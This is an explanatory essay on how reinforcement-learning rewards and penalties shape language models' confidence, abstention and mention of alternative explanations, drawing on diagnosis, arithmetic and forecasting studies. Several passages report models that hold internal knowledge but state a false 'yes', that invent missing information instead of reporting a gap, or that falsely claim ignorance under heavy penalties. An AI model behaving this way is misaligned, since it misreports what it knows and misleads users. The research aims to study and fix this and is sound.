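A small calculation shows how different rewards affect rival explanations. Before the engineer with the failing website had observed anything, the faulty release had a probability of 0.5, the overloaded database 0.3 and the network fault 0.2. Suppose a model is trained on many failures that it cannot tell apart, and these probabilities are accurate, so the release is the cause half the time. Training will tend to reinforce the way of answering that receives the highest average reward.

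### What each reward favours

The simplest reward gives 1 for naming the right cause and 0 for anything else. Always naming the release averages 0.5. A model that named each cause as often as it occurs would average only 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, because it would sometimes name the database when the release was at fault. The reward therefore favours naming the release every time. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) argues more generally that pure reward maximization encourages a model to put all its probability on the response with the highest reward.

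Naming the leading cause is not in itself a mistake. But when a model is trained this way, its repeated answers no longer show how likely the other causes are, and the reward does not encourage it to mention them in any other way.

Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty is a weight, β, times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the probabilities that do best under the combined objective:

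new probability of an answer = starting probability × exp( expected reward / β ) / ( sum of the same expression over all answers )

Training thus multiplies the starting odds between any two answers by exp(reward difference / β). Suppose the starting model names the release 50 percent of the time, the database 30 percent and the third cause 20 percent. Naming the release earns an average reward of 0.5 and naming the database earns 0.3, a difference of 0.2. With β at 0.05, the multiplier is exp(4), or about 55, so the odds of naming the release rather than the database rise from 5:3 to about 91:1.

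| Penalty weight β | Release (%) | Database (%) | Network (%) | Odds of release to database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 27 | 17 | 2 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 76 | 17 | 7 | 4.5 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 98.8 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 91 to 1 |

These are the end points of training, and a real run may stop well before reaching them. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) also proves that, with such a penalty, every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability, so the rivals never reach zero. That may make little difference to someone reading the answers. In 16 attempts, the starting model would almost always name the database at least once, while the model in the last row would have only about a one-in-six chance of doing so.

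*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the drift penalty only opposes a pressure created by maximizing the average reward. It proposes dividing the reward for each answer by the model's probability of giving that answer, so that rare answers earn more when they are right. The model then gives answers in proportion to their rewards, so here it names the three causes 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time. However, a single answer is right only 38 percent of the time instead of 50.

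When correct answers earn equal rewards, training leaves their relative odds unchanged, so a correct answer that was rare stays rare. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* finds that equal rewards, or a low weight on the penalty for departing from the original model, tend to make training aim for a narrow range of answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that if a model can't reproduce the ideal spread of valid answers exactly, a small penalty weight pushes it towards fewer and fewer of them. Less likely explanations are at a greater disadvantage than rare correct answers, because the reward also favours the likeliest explanation.

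A different approach is to make the model state its confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the Brier score of that confidence as a penalty, which they subtract from the reward for a correct answer. If the answer has probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of q, then:

expected reward = p − [ p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² ] = p² − (q − p)²

The reward is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its confidence honestly. Such a score is called a proper scoring rule. The most the model can earn on average by naming a cause is p², which is 0.25 for the release, 0.09 for the database and 0.04 for the network. Claiming to be certain of the release would earn nothing on average. The model should therefore say "the release, 50 percent". This is much better than just "the release", but it doesn't tell the engineer to look at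 the database.

Rewarding a list of answers gives the model a reason to include the second most likely cause. Suppose the probability of being the cause is 0.5 for the release, 0.3 for the database and 0.2 for the network. If the model must name two different causes and earns 1 when either is right, the best list is the release and the database, which earns 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 on average. Replacing the database with the network would lower this to 0.7.

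Two separate attempts earn less than a list. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when the reward for every answer is fixed, repeating one answer is always among the best strategies, even if only the best of several attempts counts. Varied answers help when the reward is uncertain, as it is here because failures that look the same have different causes. If the model answers twice independently and earns 1 when either answer is right, its best strategy is to name the release about 61 percent of the time, the database 35 percent and the network 3 percent. That earns about 0.61 on average, compared with 0.8 for the list, because the two answers are often the same.

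### Training a model to list three diagnoses

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (March 2026), Isha Puri and colleagues tested several of these rewards. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to give either one answer or three, with or without a Brier penalty. For the medical versions, they used 25,000 cases from DDXPlus, a dataset that pairs each patient's symptoms and history with a set of plausible conditions. A diagnosis counted as correct if it exactly matched one of those conditions.

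The table compares lists of three diagnoses. When a model gave one diagnosis at a time, the researchers asked it three times and pooled the answers. Coverage appears to be the average number of correct diagnoses per list, although the paper's formula also divides by three.

| Training | How the researchers got three diagnoses | Coverage | Share of the three that differed | Accuracy of first answer |
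|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Asked for three | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| One answer | Asked three times | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| One answer | Asked for three | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Three answers | Asked for three | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| One answer with confidence | Asked three times | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Three answers with confidence | Asked for three | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.43 |

(For the pooled answers, "first" means one chosen at random.)

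Training for three answers raised coverage from 0.62 to 0.79 but lowered the accuracy of the first answer from 0.50 to 0.42. That loss may come from writing a list rather than from the training, since the single-answer model also dropped to 0.42 when the researchers asked it for three diagnoses. The reward also doesn't depend on the order of the list, so it doesn't train the model to put its best diagnosis first.

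First-answer accuracy doesn't always fall. Puri and colleagues also used trivia questions with one right answer and removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to find it. Training for three answers raised coverage on these questions from 0.17 to 0.27, while first-answer accuracy stayed at 0.19. On a set of programming problems, first-answer accuracy rose from 0.29 to 0.49.

The Brier penalty improved calibration, as the derivation predicts. On the medical cases, the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 0.34 to 0.02 in the single-answer models. This comparison somewhat overstates the penalty's benefit, because the model trained without it had not been trained to state its confidence. But the diagnoses became even more alike, with the share of different answers falling from 0.62 to 0.50.

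Training with a fixed list length can't teach the model when its list is long enough, because the model has to name three conditions whether the evidence leaves one serious candidate or ten.

### Were the rivals erased or left unspoken?

The model trained to give a single answer could still produce some correct alternatives that it rarely gave when asked for only one. Merely asking it for three diagnoses raised coverage from 0.62 to 0.67, about three tenths of the gain from training for three. On the trivia questions, asking alone produced more than half of the gain from training.

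The rest of the gap doesn't prove that training erased anything either. Before training, the model reached a coverage of only 0.31 when asked for three diagnoses, so training for one answer more than doubled its coverage. Some of that improvement may come from learning the exact names the scoring accepts, and the model could still have lost particular diagnoses. Averages can't show such losses, so finding them would require checking each case for diagnoses that the model gave before training but not after.

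Repeated sampling has a similar limit. The single-answer model gave only about four different diagnoses in 30 attempts at a case, but a diagnosis with a 1 percent probability per attempt would be missing from all 30 about 74 percent of the time. Its absence is therefore weak evidence that the model can no longer give it.

Asking for a list can also reduce coverage. The single-answer model trained with the Brier penalty had a coverage of 0.65 when asked three times, but 0.49 when asked for three diagnoses with confidences at once. A user who asks such a model for a list of alternatives may get fewer correct answers than one who asks the same question several times.

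Studies of models' internal states provide some further evidence that training can stop a model from expressing information it still holds. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models to judge whether a statement follows from given facts and rules, under rewards that could favor a false "yes". In ten runs the model ended up answering "yes" almost every time. Yet when the researchers compared a random statement that followed from the facts and rules with a random one that did not, a probe fitted before this training still scored the first higher 92 to 99 percent of the time. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also finds that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but fail to say so.

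These results concern yes-or-no distinctions, and a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use to reach its answer. Still, the evidence as a whole points more towards models keeping rival explanations without stating them than towards models losing them. That is only partly reassuring, because a user has to know that there are alternatives worth asking for.

### When stated confidence still misleads

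Proper scoring rules reward honest confidence estimates, but training doesn't always produce them. On the trivia questions with missing paragraphs, the list of three answers contained the right one less than 30 percent of the time, so the model's confidences should have added up to less than 0.3 on average. Puri and colleagues found that they instead tended to add up to 1, which left no probability for answers not on the list, even though the Brier penalty punished this. The researchers think this tendency was already strong in the starting model and that training didn't explore enough to change it.

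Confidence can also be fairly accurate on average but useless for deciding which answers to trust. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, measure the largest share of questions a model can answer while keeping errors among those answers to 5 percent. A model trained with Damani and colleagues' reward could answer only 0.8 percent of mathematics questions within that limit, although 73 percent of its answers were right. This can happen when many answers share the highest confidence. If a third of all answers have a confidence of 1 and 6 percent of those are wrong, no confidence cutoff keeps errors to 5 percent.

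Rodriguez and Rohrbach argue that rewards that judge each answer separately push confidence towards 0 or 1. The derivation above doesn't support this as a general claim, because a model that can't tell whether its answer is right earns the most reward by stating the true probability that it is right. But a model may behave differently in practice, because each outcome it learns from is either 0 or 1.

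Their alternative, CARE, compares confidences across questions. It sorts a batch of answers by confidence and finds the cutoff that keeps errors within a chosen limit. Correct answers above the cutoff and wrong answers below it earn a reward, and answers on the wrong side lose one. Further rewards encourage the model to use many different confidence values. The share of mathematics questions the model could answer within a 5 percent error limit rose from 0.8 to 42.4 percent, with no change in accuracy. After training on trivia, the share on other kinds of questions rose from 12.3 to 23.6 percent.

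The cutoff reward isn't a proper scoring rule, however. With a fixed cutoff, a model maximizes its expected reward by giving a confidence of 1 to any answer that is more likely right than wrong. The additional rewards must therefore help keep confidences distinct, and the resulting numbers may be more useful for ranking answers than as probabilities.

### Making "I don't know" worth saying

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that under right-or-wrong grading, giving no answer is never the best choice, because any guess has some chance of earning a point. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked gave no credit for "I don't know".

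They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For an answer with probability p of being right:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper gives the penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3). If the model has a 0.5 probability of naming the right release, answering would lose a point on average, so it should abstain. With a threshold of 0.4, it should answer.

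The rule only determines whether a model should answer. A hedged answer such as "Probably the release, but check the database" doesn't fit any of its three categories, a limitation that Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Stating a threshold may also have little effect unless the model has learned to use it. When Kim and Jung gave models exams with no correct option, changing the size of the penalty hardly affected how often the models guessed.

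Reasoning training, by contrast, seems to have made models less likely to abstain when they should. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions from 20 datasets, including more than 35,000 that called for abstention. In one of these, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. When they should have abstained, two models trained to reason did so 24 percent less often, on average, than the ordinary assistants they came from.

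The drop occurred even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training had made the models more accurate. The models often invented the missing information. Their chains of thought contained more expressions of doubt than their answers did, which again suggests that they detected the problem but didn't report it. Letting one of them reason for longer improved its accuracy but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. Instructions on when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

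This is weaker evidence about rewards than it seems, because both reasoning models learned by imitating other models' chains of thought. The Olmo 3 models also lost most of their diversity during imitation. More direct evidence comes from Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published a version after each training stage. SFT and DPO mostly improved abstention, though not on questions with missing context, and RLVR then made it worse. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that clear-cut rewards for correct answers caused the decline. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from one family of models, and the responses were classified as abstentions or not by a judge model that was right 88 percent of the time.

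Newer models still have the problem. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares seven reasoning models on answerable and unanswerable questions. The models tended to do worse on the unanswerable questions, where they should have abstained, and wrote at least as much reasoning for them as for the answerable ones. Their instruction-tuned counterparts didn't show the same gap, so the paper attributes it to reasoning training. Rewarding efficient reasoning improved abstention.

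A more obvious remedy is to include questions that have no answer in the training. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a 2025 study by Song, Shi and Zhao in which reinforcement learning made models less likely to decline unsolvable mathematics problems. Adding such problems to the training, and rewarding refusal only on them, led the models to decline them again. This supports Anthropic's view that leaving impossible tasks out of Mythos 5's final training was a mistake.

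### The threshold between guessing and giving up

Bottman and Oblomkov also tried to predict, before training, whether a given reward would make a model attempt an answer or retreat to a response that needs no checking. Their prediction compares three numbers:

- p is the share of the model's attempts that succeed before training
- r is the reward for a successful attempt
- b is the reward for the response that nobody checks

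An attempt earns p × r on average and the unchecked response always earns b, so the model should keep making attempts when pr/b is greater than 1. The model writes eight responses to each problem, and training compares their rewards directly, making those that earn more than the group's average more likely.

In the abstention task, an attempt is a numerical answer to a school arithmetic problem, and the unchecked response is "I don't know". A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ. Adding λ to all three changes none of the comparisons, so one can equally say that "I don't know" earns b = λ, a right answer earns r = 1 + λ and a wrong one earns nothing. The starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was right 70.1 percent of the time when it answered, so p is 0.701. The ratio equals 1 when:

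λ = p / (1 − p) = 0.701 / 0.299 = 2.34

A larger penalty should make the model give up. This is the same rule as Kalai and colleagues', with t = λ/(1 + λ).

| Penalty λ | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | pr/b before training | Problems declined after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.37 | 1.90 | 1 and 3 (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 0.65 | 1.07 | 3 |
| 2.93 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 6 |
| 9.38 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 99 or more (two runs) |

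Before training, the model declined 2 percent of the problems. After training with the highest penalty for mistakes, it declined nearly all of them, including every test problem that it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Kalai and colleagues' rule assumes that a model decides whether to answer each question separately, but this model learned to decline problems in general. Too high a penalty can therefore lead a model to claim ignorance falsely, just as too low a penalty leads it to guess.

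In the run at 2.93, the model kept answering although it was predicted to stop. Training improved its arithmetic, and its accuracy passed the required 0.75 within 40 steps. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race, because the model has to improve before it stops answering. At 9.38, accuracy reached only 0.77 and 0.80 before the model stopped answering.

They tested this explanation on the logic problems with a lottery that rewarded attempts at random, at the starting model's success rate. The average reward was initially the same as when attempts were checked, but improving did not increase it. With a ratio of 0.95, the models whose attempts were checked recovered in all four runs, while the models in the lottery collapsed in all four. A reward that is slightly too low can still work if it rises as the model improves.

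Rewarding attempts too much fails for another reason. In a third task, the model had to say whether a Python function was correct. Saying "correct" always earned b, while saying "buggy" earned r if the model also supplied an input that exposed the bug. Raising the ratio of r to b to 3 made two models very good at spotting buggy programs, but they recognized only 45 and 52 percent of the correct programs, down from 80 and 74 percent before training. At a ratio of 2, neither model lost this ability.

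This happened because an update that made "buggy" more likely for one program made it more likely for almost every program. When the researchers trained one model only on buggy programs, it called none of the correct programs correct. The best ratio for these models was therefore above 1 but below about 2.2. The abstention task couldn't reveal such an upper limit because every problem in it had an answer.

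Bottman and Oblomkov recommend starting with a generous ratio and lowering it once the model has improved. With this method, at least 67 percent of the relevant answers on the harder logic problems stayed honest throughout three runs. Models trained at the same reward from the start fell to between 4 and 15 percent. All their models were small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and many results come from a single run. Near the threshold, runs that differed only in the order of their training data could end very differently.

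### What forecasting contests can and can't show

Forecasting contests score probabilities, so an overconfident forecaster loses points on average. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a series called FutureEval, in which developers enter bots built on language models. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. A team of ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions for comparison.

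The leading AI models have probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on a separate test called ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. By contrast, some forecasts by the older models in the belief-entrenchment study were worse than always answering 0.5.

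So systems built on these models can produce good probabilities despite modern post-training. But we can't tell from the contests which part of the training helped or did harm, because they don't compare two versions of one model that differ only in their reward. The bots also differ in the software around the model, which, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*, makes a much larger difference when everyone uses a leading model. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) also runs models on a fixed prompt, which removes the differences in software but not those in training.

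Some of that software could even hide premature commitment. Metaculus lists averaging several forecasts among the best practices for building bots. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.65, and a model forecasts 0.95 on one run and 0.35 on the next. Each forecast has an expected Brier score of about 0.32, worse than the 0.25 for always forecasting 0.5. Their average, 0.65, has an expected score of about 0.23, the best possible. The bot is well calibrated even though both of the model's forecasts were off by 0.3.

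The contests also leave out much of abduction. The questions state the possible outcomes, so a bot doesn't need to generate them, and Metaculus (2026) notes that its normal FutureEval tournaments don't require bots to update their forecasts. A bot could therefore do well without showing whether it would revise a forecast when given new evidence. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same forecasting questions, rewarding one for picking the right outcome and the other for accurate probabilities. They could then give both copies new evidence in stages.
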